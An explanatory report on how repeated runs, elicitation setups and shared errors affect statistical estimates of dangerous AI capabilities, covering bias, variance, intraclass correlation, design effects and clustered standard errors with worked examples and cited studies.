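# How repeated runs and imperfect elicitation affect estimates of dangerous AI capabilities

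## What does a dangerous-capability test try to estimate?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that might cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, helping to design a biological weapon or manipulating people. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. The tests are needed because training shapes a model as a whole rather than skill by skill, so developers learn what it can do mostly by trying it out.

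The same model can solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next, so evaluators repeat each task several times and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct for poor instructions, too few tools or too little room to work, which lower the model's performance in every run. In statistics, variance is the spread in results due to chance, and bias is the average error that remains no matter how often the test is repeated. To say how large either error is, evaluators must first specify the quantity they want to estimate, and there are at least three candidates.

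### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators identify ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and can run safely in a laboratory, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model can do them, that triggers an action, such as holding back the release or stopping further training until someone has dealt with the risk. Barnett and Thiergart note that the procedure relies on a usually unstated assumption that if evaluators cannot get the model to do well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release.

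Test results lead to action through capability thresholds, which are levels of measured capability at which a developer or regulator has said that precautions must change. Current practice often consists only of comparing results with these thresholds, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The European Union's code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet part of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withdraw it, or add safeguards, and then assess it again. A difference of a few percentage points on a set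 of tasks can therefore greatly affect whether a model is released.

### Tasks, runs and setups

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that evaluators present to a model. In a cyber evaluation, a task might be to find and exploit a flaw in a program. A run is one attempt by the model at one task. Runs of the same task can have different results because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Some variation remains even when that randomness is set to zero, for instance because of how a provider's computers process requests in batches.

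A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a test network, it needs a scaffold (often called a "harness"), software that prompts the model repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. The evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) the model may read and write during one run.

Choices like these belong to elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the main techniques:

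- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split a problem into parts
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access
- generating several candidate answers and choosing the best
- a scaffold that guides the model through repeated refinement
- several copies of the model that criticise one another or debate

Fine-tuning, which is further training on the kind of task in question, is another elicitation method. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says its methods often transfer poorly between models or tasks. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

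A setup is one complete choice of elicitation: the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the token budget, the number of answers the model may submit and any fine-tuning. Changing any of these may change the same model's success rate. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison in which a single model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the harness. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the observed rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a paper reports what a model can do without describing the elicitation, its claim is really about a testing configuration.

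### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The **average rate** is each task's probability of success in a single run under one fixed setup, averaged over the tasks. It suits comparisons between models and describes what to expect from an ordinary run.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is more uncertain because the evaluators could have picked other questions. Risk work is usually concerned with the second, since a test of 50 laboratory exercises is meant to estimate how well the model would do on similar exercises.

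The **reachable rate** is the success rate that a particular actor could achieve with the best setup within that actor's means, so it is undefined until the actor is specified. UK AISI notes that malicious actors vary in their skill at elicitation, in the expert knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing power they can pay for. A lone amateur and a state intelligence service could therefore have quite different reachable rates with the same model.

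Rules for evaluators increasingly call for estimating this number. Under the code that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario they are assessing, as well as the tools and scaffolds expected in ordinary use. Under one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer should similarly extrapolate from the resources it spent on elicitation to those of the actors in its threat models. METR (2024), a nonprofit evaluator, advises testers with several versions of a model or scaffold to use whichever performs best.

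The definition works less well when the worry is a model that acts on its own. No human attacker's budget can then set the limit, so evaluators would have to get close to the most the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for misuse, but saw no way to justify one for autonomous action.

**The chance of any success.** This is the probability of at least one success in n attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

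1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 95% in three hundred. Evaluators often call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. It is most relevant when an attacker can retry easily and needs to succeed only once, and less relevant when the first failure would alert the defenders. These figures rely on the strong assumption that attempts are independent. If attempts tend to fail for the same reason, extra attempts add less than the formula implies.

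These numbers can differ widely in practice. The UK AI Security Institute has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Riegler and colleagues report that the first model to complete it, a preview that Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The estimated average rate is therefore 30%, but an attacker with ten independent attempts at the same odds would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The reachable rate can't be estimated from these attempts, because that would require trying other setups.

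The elicitation gap is the reachable rate minus the average rate under the evaluator's setup. The reachable rate depends on the actor, so the same test result can have a small gap for one attacker and a large gap for another. The gap can also be negative. Evaluators are sometimes given a version of the model without safety training and allowed to fine-tune it, while the public has only monitored access. The evaluators may then do better than most attackers could.

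Two similar terms have different meanings. *Frontier Lag* uses "publication elicitation gap" for the way this shortfall appears in the academic literature. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap", which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises as the distance between assessment before release and usefulness or risk in the real world. This term is broader because it also covers errors that make a model look better than it is, such as those from narrow tests or from test questions that leaked into the training data.

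### Why one success counts for more than one failure

A model can do something if it sometimes succeeds under at least one setup, so one genuine success proves the capability. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed in that run, under that setup. The model may have failed by chance, misread the instructions or refused because of its safety training, or a tool may have crashed. METR calls easily fixable failures "spurious", to distinguish them from real limits on what the model can do. Riegler and colleagues conclude that a developer's own evaluation gives a lower bound on capability, which someone with a better scaffold, more compute or better hunches about the model may exceed.

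Kaur quantifies the asymmetry between successes and failures as evidence. Suppose a testing procedure produces a reproducible false success with probability ε. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. If successes are rare even for a capable model, a run of failures barely changes the odds, because a capable model would probably have failed too. Failures are stronger evidence when the procedure usually succeeds on models known to have the ability.

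A model that finds the answer online has not shown that it can do the task, so its success is not genuine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a genuine success leaves other questions open, including how reliably the model would succeed and when it would attempt the task at all.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If the evaluators miss a danger, the developer may release a model that helps someone carry out an attack. If they raise a false alarm, the developer delays a useful product or pays for safeguards it did not need. Kaur measures this difference with a loss ratio L, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. To minimise expected loss, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. A regulator who sets L at 100 should want the probability of danger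 to be about 1% or less before release. If the regulator starts from even odds, the tests would have to shift those odds towards safety by a factor of 100.

In this setting, underestimating a model's capabilities is therefore more worrying than overestimating them by the same amount. But if L is finite, there is some level of evidence at which further delay does more harm than it prevents, so evaluators need not always assume the worst.

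### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests a model on 50 cyber tasks, with five runs per task, all under the same setup. The developer has promised to add stronger safeguards before release if a well-resourced attacker could use the model to reach a 40% success rate on these tasks.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Runs | 250 (50 tasks × 5) |
| Measured success under the evaluator's setup | 75 of 250, or 30% |
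| Capability threshold | 40% |
| Success rate reachable by a well-resourced attacker | 45% |
| Elicitation gap for that attacker | 15 percentage points |

The evaluator knows only the 30%, not the 45%. The model appears to be ten points below the threshold, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards, which the developer's own rule would require at 45%. The EU code calls for a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. Adding five points to the measured rate would still have left the model below the threshold, at 35%, but adding ten or more would have triggered the safeguards. Another thousand runs under the same setup would only have made the evaluator more certain of the 30%.

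The average also doesn't determine how likely the model is to solve a task at least once in several attempts. Suppose the model always solves 15 of the 50 tasks and never solves the other 35. Its average is 30%, and after five attempts at each task it has still solved only 30% of them. If it instead had a 30% chance on every task, its average would be the same, but after five independent attempts at each it would be expected to solve 1 − 0.7^5 of them, or about 83%. Any other pattern with the same average gives a figure between these two, and the evaluator has to look at the results task by task to find it.

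## What does averaging over repeated runs improve, and what does it leave unchanged?

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the random variation in results on each task. It doesn't reduce the random error from which tasks the evaluators happened to pick, or the bias from a weak elicitation setup. Evaluators can estimate both kinds of random error from their own results, but they can't detect the bias from those results, however many runs they make.

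### How bias and variance combine

Imagine that evaluators repeat a whole evaluation many times. Each repetition gives a slightly different estimate of the target quantity, the exact number they want to know. The error of any one estimate has two parts:

estimate − target = (estimate − average estimate) + (average estimate − target).

The first bracket is luck and changes from one repetition to the next. The second is the bias, which stays the same. To get a typical size for the error, statisticians square it and average over the repetitions. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of the luck, the square of the bias, and twice their product. The product averages out to zero, because the luck is as often positive as negative in the sense that matters here: its average is zero by definition. That leaves

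mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The square root of this number gives the typical error in the same units as the score. Because the two parts add as squares, the larger one accounts for most of the total. With a bias of 15 points and a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 5 points, the typical error is √(225 + 25), or about 15.8 points. Removing all of the chance error would only reduce it to 15.

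### Two sources of chance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a language model's score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to variation in the model's answers to the same question. The same split works for any evaluation with N tasks and R runs of each.

Under a fixed setup, each task has its own probability of success, p. A single run either succeeds or fails, and its variance is p(1 − p). The average of R independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/R. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, and it measures how inconsistent the model is on a given task. The between-task variance is the variance of p itself, which measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model. If the evaluators draw their N tasks independently from a large pool of similar ones, the variance of the overall score is

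(between-task variance + within-task variance / R) / N.

Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second. Weaknesses in the setup that affect every run don't appear in the formula.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the two components of variance always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate, so the average determines their total but not the split between them. The intraclass correlation is the between-task variance divided by this total. The two patterns described earlier both have a 30% average but have opposite splits. If the model always solves 15 of 50 tasks and never solves the others, the correlation is 1 and a second run of any task adds nothing to the estimate. If it has a 30% chance on every task, the correlation is 0 and a second run improves the estimate as much as a new task would.

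Real results fall between these extremes, and two tests with the same average can fall at different points. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of questions. One set consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their scores varied more from one table question to another.

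### Similar tasks or these tasks

The formula above answers the question of how well the model would do on similar tasks. If evaluators only want to describe the tasks in front of them, no luck of the draw is involved, so the between-task variance drops out. The variance is then

within-task variance / (N × R),

which shrinks towards zero as the runs accumulate. As NIST points out, two models can differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

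Averaging over repeated runs makes a score more precise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words). Each of the twelve combinations attempted the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though the setup was the same. One model's ten scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The average of all ten has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

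Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a calculation for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the suite and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

Evaluators can't always estimate how well a model would do on tasks they haven't tested, which is usually what matters for risk. The simulated corporate network that a model completed in 3 of 10 attempts is a single task. More attempts would give a more precise estimate of the model's success rate on that network, but very little information about how it would do on another.

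### The 50-task example again

In the invented example, the model succeeds in 30% of runs under the evaluator's setup, and a well-resourced attacker could reach 45%. The total variance of a single run is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the intraclass correlation is 0.7, the between-task variance is 0.147 and the within-task variance is 0.063.

With one run per task, the standard error for similar tasks is √(0.21/50), or 6.5 points. Five runs per task reduce the within-task part of the variance to 0.0126 and the standard error to 5.6 points. The 200 extra runs therefore reduce the standard error by less than a point, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 5.4 points.

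Now add the bias. If the target is the attacker's 45%, the evaluator's estimate is 15 points too low on average.

| Runs per task | Standard error for similar tasks (points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Chance that a 95% interval contains 45% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 36% |
| 5 | 5.6 | 16.0 | 24% |
| Unlimited | 5.4 | 15.9 | 21% |

The last column shows how often the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, contains the target. (The figures use the normal approximation, which is a bit rough with 50 tasks.) Without bias, the interval would contain the target in about 95% of evaluations. Here it does so in about a third at best, and less often as the evaluators do more work.

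This happens because the interval is centred on the wrong number. With one run per task, the interval is wide and the estimate varies a lot, so an evaluation that gives 35% will have an interval that reaches past 45%. More runs bring the estimates closer to 30% and narrow the intervals, so fewer of them reach 45%. Coverage depends on how large the bias is relative to the standard error. A bias of one standard error reduces the coverage of a nominal 95% interval from 95% to 83%, two standard errors reduce it to 48%, and three to 15%. Any improvement in precision shrinks the standard error, so the same bias reduces coverage further.

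The effect is much stronger if the evaluators report an interval for these 50 tasks only. The standard error is then 3.5 points with one run per task and 1.6 with five. If the attacker's rate on the same tasks is 45%, the interval contains it about 1% of the time with one run and practically never with five. With one run per task, the interval would reach the developer's 40% threshold in about one evaluation in five, which might at least prompt someone to look again. With five runs, the chance of reaching it is below one in 100,000.

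Adding more tasks doesn't solve this either. With 500 tasks and one run of each, the root mean squared error is still 15.1 points. Halving the elicitation gap would reduce it to 9.9 points with the original 50 tasks and one run of each.

Precision is still useful. A wide interval that contains the true value by accident gives a decision-maker little information, and an evaluator who knew the bias could correct for it and would then want as much precision as possible. But the interval's width is often the only measure of uncertainty that readers see. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found a related effect when evaluators leave out the uncertainty due to their choice of prompt and grading model. In simulations, the standard intervals missed the true value more often as the number of test items grew. Messing recommends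 averaging over several prompts and graders, but notes that this does not remove any bias they share.

### How much repetition has bought in practice

The intraclass correlation sets the limit on how much repeated runs can improve a single score. With unlimited runs, only the between-task variance remains, so the standard error for similar tasks shrinks to √(intraclass correlation) times its one-run value. At an intraclass correlation of 0.7, it shrinks by 16%, as in the example.

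Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit for code-writing in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, using two different prompts and five runs per prompt. The website's judge marked each of the 15,840 programs as accepted or not. On average, the models passed about 80% of the problems either in all five runs or in none, which left little inconsistency to average away. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that would gain most. These figures leave out two models whose settings were not comparable. The limit barely changed between the two prompts.

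This result comes from one benchmark at one temperature, 0.3, which is lower than many evaluators use. Each problem took a single reply, whereas many dangerous-capability tests involve long sequences of actions, where a chance difference early on can send a run in a different direction. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text.

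Repetition seems to help more on such agentic tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave models with web search up to 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a test of multi-step research and tool use. On the hardest level, GPT-4o's intraclass correlation was only 0.30, so repetition could narrow its interval by up to 45%. On the same questions, the newer GPT-5's was 0.63. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, variation between attempts exceeded variation between scenarios on all nine measures, and the intraclass correlation for completing the task was 0.27–0.31.

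It would therefore be a mistake to apply Zhou and colleagues' 14% to a cyber evaluation. But even when the correlation is low, more runs don't correct a biased estimate. If the correlation in the 50-task example were 0.3 instead of 0.7, unlimited runs would cut the standard error from 6.5 to 3.5 points, but the root mean squared error would still be 15.4 points, and the interval would contain 45% only about 1% of the time.

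### Counting every run as independent

In the example, with five runs on each of 50 tasks, the standard error is 5.6 points for estimating performance on similar tasks and 1.6 points for estimating performance on these 50 tasks. Treating the 250 results as independent observations gives √(0.21/250), or 2.9 points, which is wrong for either purpose.

For similar tasks, pooling understates the variance by a factor known as the design effect:

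1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation.

With five runs of each of 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.7 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 3.8. The effective number of runs is therefore 250/3.8, or about 66, so the evaluator learns as much about similar tasks as they would from running 66 different tasks once each. Even unlimited repetition of the same 50 tasks would raise the effective number only to 50/0.7, or about 71.

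In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed set. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, compared with 18.2 for new problems and 4.1 for the 99 in the fixed set. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the average for new problems only 60–72% of the time.

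The standard correction is the clustered standard error. Social scientists had long used it for grouped data, and Miller brought it to AI evaluations. It adds a term to the ordinary variance of the average. To calculate that term, we take every pair of results in the same group, multiply their differences from the overall average, add up the products, and divide by the square of the total number of results. If results in a group tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

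When each group consists of repeated runs of one task, and every task has the same number of runs, the evaluator can get essentially the same result more simply by averaging each task's runs and then computing an ordinary standard error from the 50 task averages.

Tasks can also form groups. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A cyber suite with ten exercises built around the same piece of software may have the same problem, so the evaluator should treat the software as the group. Even Mustahsan and colleagues, who derive the correct two-level variance, mistakenly recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals in the same paper.

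### Choosing the number of repeats

If runs were the only expense, evaluators would get the most precise estimate by using as many tasks as possible and running each one once. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Using 100 tasks with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten tasks with 40 runs each.

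Good tasks cost money too, though, especially if experts have to write them and check that they work. Suppose a task costs T to create and each run costs C. The total cost is N × (T + R × C). For a given budget, the number of repeats that minimises the variance for similar tasks is

R* = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (T / C)].

Zhou and colleagues apply this formula to their benchmark. Repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five repeats are optimal when a new problem costs about 88 runs. In the 50-task example, where the model is slightly less consistent, five repeats are optimal when a task costs about 58 runs. The exact number of repeats matters little. Sticking with five would widen the interval by 1.3% if problems were really ten times as expensive as Zhou and colleagues assumed, and by 9% if they were a tenth as expensive.

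They think a better reason to repeat runs is that evaluators can't separate the two kinds of variance with only one run per task. Two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate. Repeated runs also show how consistently a model solves tasks, which the average doesn't. One model tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five.

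Repeated runs need not be spread evenly across items. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for estimating how many items in a fixed set have a success probability above a chosen level. The method chooses each next run according to how much it is likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty. On two small sets of agentic tasks, it needed 43–44% fewer runs than an even spread. It gave little advantage on a set of harmful requests because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them, leaving little uncertainty to reduce.

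### A shortcut that adds bias

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeated runs, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most likely next word, so it should give the same answer every time. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, so a single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps.

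Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the score itself. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero with the same scaffold. Another model showed no significant difference. An evaluator who chose temperature zero to get stable results from DeepSWE-preview would have introduced an elicitation gap of at least 11 points, and the scores would still have varied from run to run by about as much as at temperature 1.0.

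### Comparing two models or two setups

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, appears to contradict Zhou and colleagues. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks and found that noise from variation in the models' answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was usually less than half the standard error due to the answers. Wang concludes that averaging over repeated answers can greatly increase the power to detect differences between models.

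The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to the score of one model, while Wang's result applies to the difference between two. If both models find the same tasks hard, a suite with too many hard tasks lowers both scores, and most of that error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The run-to-run noise doesn't cancel, because each model's luck is its own. For the difference, the between-task part is

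between-task variance of A + between-task variance of B − 2 × covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two models' success probabilities rise and fall together across tasks. The within-task parts simply add.

Suppose a second model has the same two variances as the model in the 50-task example, and the correlation between their success probabilities is 0.9. For a single model's score, the between-task variance was more than twice the within-task variance (0.147 against 0.063). For the difference between the two models' scores, the between-task variance is 2 × 0.147 × (1 − 0.9), or about 0.03, and the within-task variance is 0.126, more than four times as large. Five runs per task instead of one would cut the standard error of the difference from 5.6 to 3.3 points, and unlimited runs would cut it to 2.4. The assumed correlation is plausible because it would produce a correlation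 of 0.63 between the models' single-run results, and Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models.

Temperature explains some of the remaining difference. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, close to the lower of these settings.

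Which finding applies depends on the decision. A comparison between one model and a capability threshold gets only the modest benefit that Zhou and colleagues describe, because the threshold is a fixed number with no noise to cancel. Wang's result applies when a developer asks whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor. The bias may also cancel in that comparison if the setup holds both models back equally. It won't cancel if the new model needs a larger token budget or a different scaffold to show its advantage.

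The same reasoning applies when evaluators compare two setups on one model to look for better elicitation. If the figures above held for two scaffolds, an evaluator running each of 50 tasks once per scaffold would need an improvement of about 16 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With five runs of each task, 9 points would be enough. Repeated runs can therefore help evaluators recognise a better setup, although they can't reduce the bias of a given setup.

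## What happens when all runs share the same weaknesses?

Even a weak influence shared by all runs can make 250 runs no more informative than about 30 independent ones. It also makes the model look less capable than it is if the shared errors lower its scores.

### What the runs have in common

The runs of one evaluation usually share the whole setup, including any missing or misleading instructions in the prompt and any bugs in the scaffold and tools. They also share:

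- the model's safety training, which may lead it to refuse the same kinds of request every time
- the scoring rule
- the evaluators' own ideas about how to approach the tasks
- the model's habits, such as trying the same approach again

A single mismatch between a model and its harness can affect a large share of the runs. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 out of 100 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. In 261 inspected Goose runs, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, nearly all to a file-reading tool. Other models read the files through the command line instead. An evaluator who used only Goose would probably have kept getting scores near 26, however often they repeated the suite.

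The fault can also be in the code around the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Messing tried five prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Four gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which made many replies run too long and get cut off.

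Habits are harder to fix because they belong to the model. In *Align While Search* (2025), GPT-4o-mini searched simulated homes for an object. The layout and the object's location changed each time, but the number of distinct action sequences was only 21% of the number of runs. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes similar repetition within single runs. The models had to write a file that would crash a flawed version of the image program GraphicsMagick. In one run, the model submitted 243 candidate files, largely repeating itself. In another, the model had been submitting the same structure since its 24th candidate, and the program crashed as soon as the model corrected one wrong byte.

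Runs can share such habits and still be statistically independent. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers by a small Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. The answers to a typical problem were only about as varied as 13 equally common answers. Yet the model's success rate on each problem barely changed across five separate sessions, and the estimated correlation within a problem was 0.0007, so the runs were practically independent with the task and setup fixed.

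Runs from one setup are correlated when evaluators use them to draw conclusions about setups in general. If the setup is worse than most, its runs all tend to fall below the average across setups, or above it if the setup is better. Checking whether the runs are independent within that setup won't reveal this problem, because within the setup they are independent.

### The effective number of runs

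The design effect, introduced earlier for runs of the same task, applies to anything that runs share. Suppose each run's result has variance σ², counting everything that could have turned out differently, and any two runs have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. R runs contribute Rσ², and the R(R − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρσ² each. To get the variance of the mean, we divide by R²:

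[Rσ² + R(R − 1)ρσ²] / R² = σ²(1 + (R − 1)ρ) / R.

This is the same as

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / R.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the runs accumulate. The first doesn't depend on R at all, so the variance can never fall below ρσ². With independent runs the variance would be σ²/R, so the effective number of runs is

R / (1 + (R − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ. If pairs of runs differ in how strongly they correlate, Bay and Yearick note, the formula still holds with ρ as the average over all pairs.

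| Runs made | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 | Effective number if ρ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred runs are worth 3.3 independent ones, and a million would still be worth 3.3. Some levels of precision are therefore out of reach. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people rating AI answers, solves the formula for the number of observations needed to match n independent ones:

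n(1 − ρ) / (1 − nρ).

At ρ = 0.3, matching three independent runs takes 21 runs. Matching four is impossible.

The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to the statistician Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Repeated answers from a language model can be highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item in a test set ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model. Even for the model whose ratings were least correlated, doubling the number of ratings would have raised the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89.

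### Why the results don't reveal a shared error

Each run's result is the sum of the target quantity, the setup's error, and that run's random error. The setup's error is the same in every run, so it is also in their average. Evaluators estimate the standard error from how far the runs lie from their average, and subtracting the average cancels the setup's error. The spread is therefore the same whether the setup's error is zero or minus 15 points.

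Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, prove a version of this for the wording of test questions. Adding any constant to the model's true accuracy and subtracting it from the effect of the wording leaves the predicted results unchanged. No analysis of those results can separate the two, so the evaluator needs other wordings or outside information.

The spread among runs under one setup reflects only the variance they don't share, (1 − ρ)σ², so an evaluator who relies on it will understate the standard error. With 100 runs and ρ = 0.3, the evaluator would estimate the variance of the mean as 0.007σ², but the formula above gives 0.307σ². The reported standard error would be too small by a factor of 6.6.

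### One setup five times, or five setups once

To measure the effect of the setup, evaluators have to vary it, ideally in a crossed design, where they run every setup on every task. If each setup got different tasks, they couldn't tell whether a low score came from a poor setup or from harder tasks.

Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks and can do 250 runs. They could run one setup five times on each task, or five setups once on each task. Suppose also that each setup shifts the scores on all tasks equally, that these shifts have a standard deviation of 8 points across setups, and that the evaluator draws setups at random from a large pool to estimate the pool's average. The other figures come from the invented example.

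| | One setup, five runs per task | Five setups, one run per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error from the choice of setup (points) | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Error from the choice of tasks and from luck (points) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Total standard error (points) | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Standard error that the evaluator can estimate from the results (points) | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Spreading the same number of runs across five setups instead of one reduces the setup part of the error from 8 points to 8/√5, or 3.6 points. The evaluator who uses one setup reports a smaller error than the evaluator who uses five, even though the actual error is larger.

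A standard deviation of 8 points creates only weak dependence between runs. At a 30% success rate, the variance of a single run is 0.21, and the 8 points contribute 0.0064 of that, so the correlation between two runs on different tasks under the same setup is only about 0.03. But all 250 runs share the setup, so even on 250 different tasks they would give only about as much information as 29 independent runs. Adding more tasks could not raise that number above 33.

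In practice, some setups help on some tasks and hurt on others. Messing's formula for crossed designs has a term for this. With N tasks, V setups and R runs of each combination, and leaving out the terms for grading models and temperature, the variance of the average is roughly

task variance / N + setup variance / V + task-by-setup variance / (N × V) + run variance / (N × V × R).

Only more setups reduce the second term. Extra runs of each combination reduce only the last.

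Five setups are a small sample, so an estimated standard deviation of 8 points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 5 to 23. With only one run per combination of setup and task, the evaluator also can't tell whether a setup suits a particular task or just got lucky on it. *MedicalHarness* (2026) handles the equivalent problem for models and harnesses by repeating every combination with several random seeds, so it can report the variation between reruns separately.

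The figure of 3.6 points is also correct only if the five setups have unrelated errors, which is unlikely if one team built them all. If the errors of any two setups have a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives 6.2 points, and adding more setups from that team could not bring it below 5.7. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, 16 language models assessed classroom transcripts using three prompting strategies. Any improvement from changing the prompt was likely to be small compared with the error that all the models shared.

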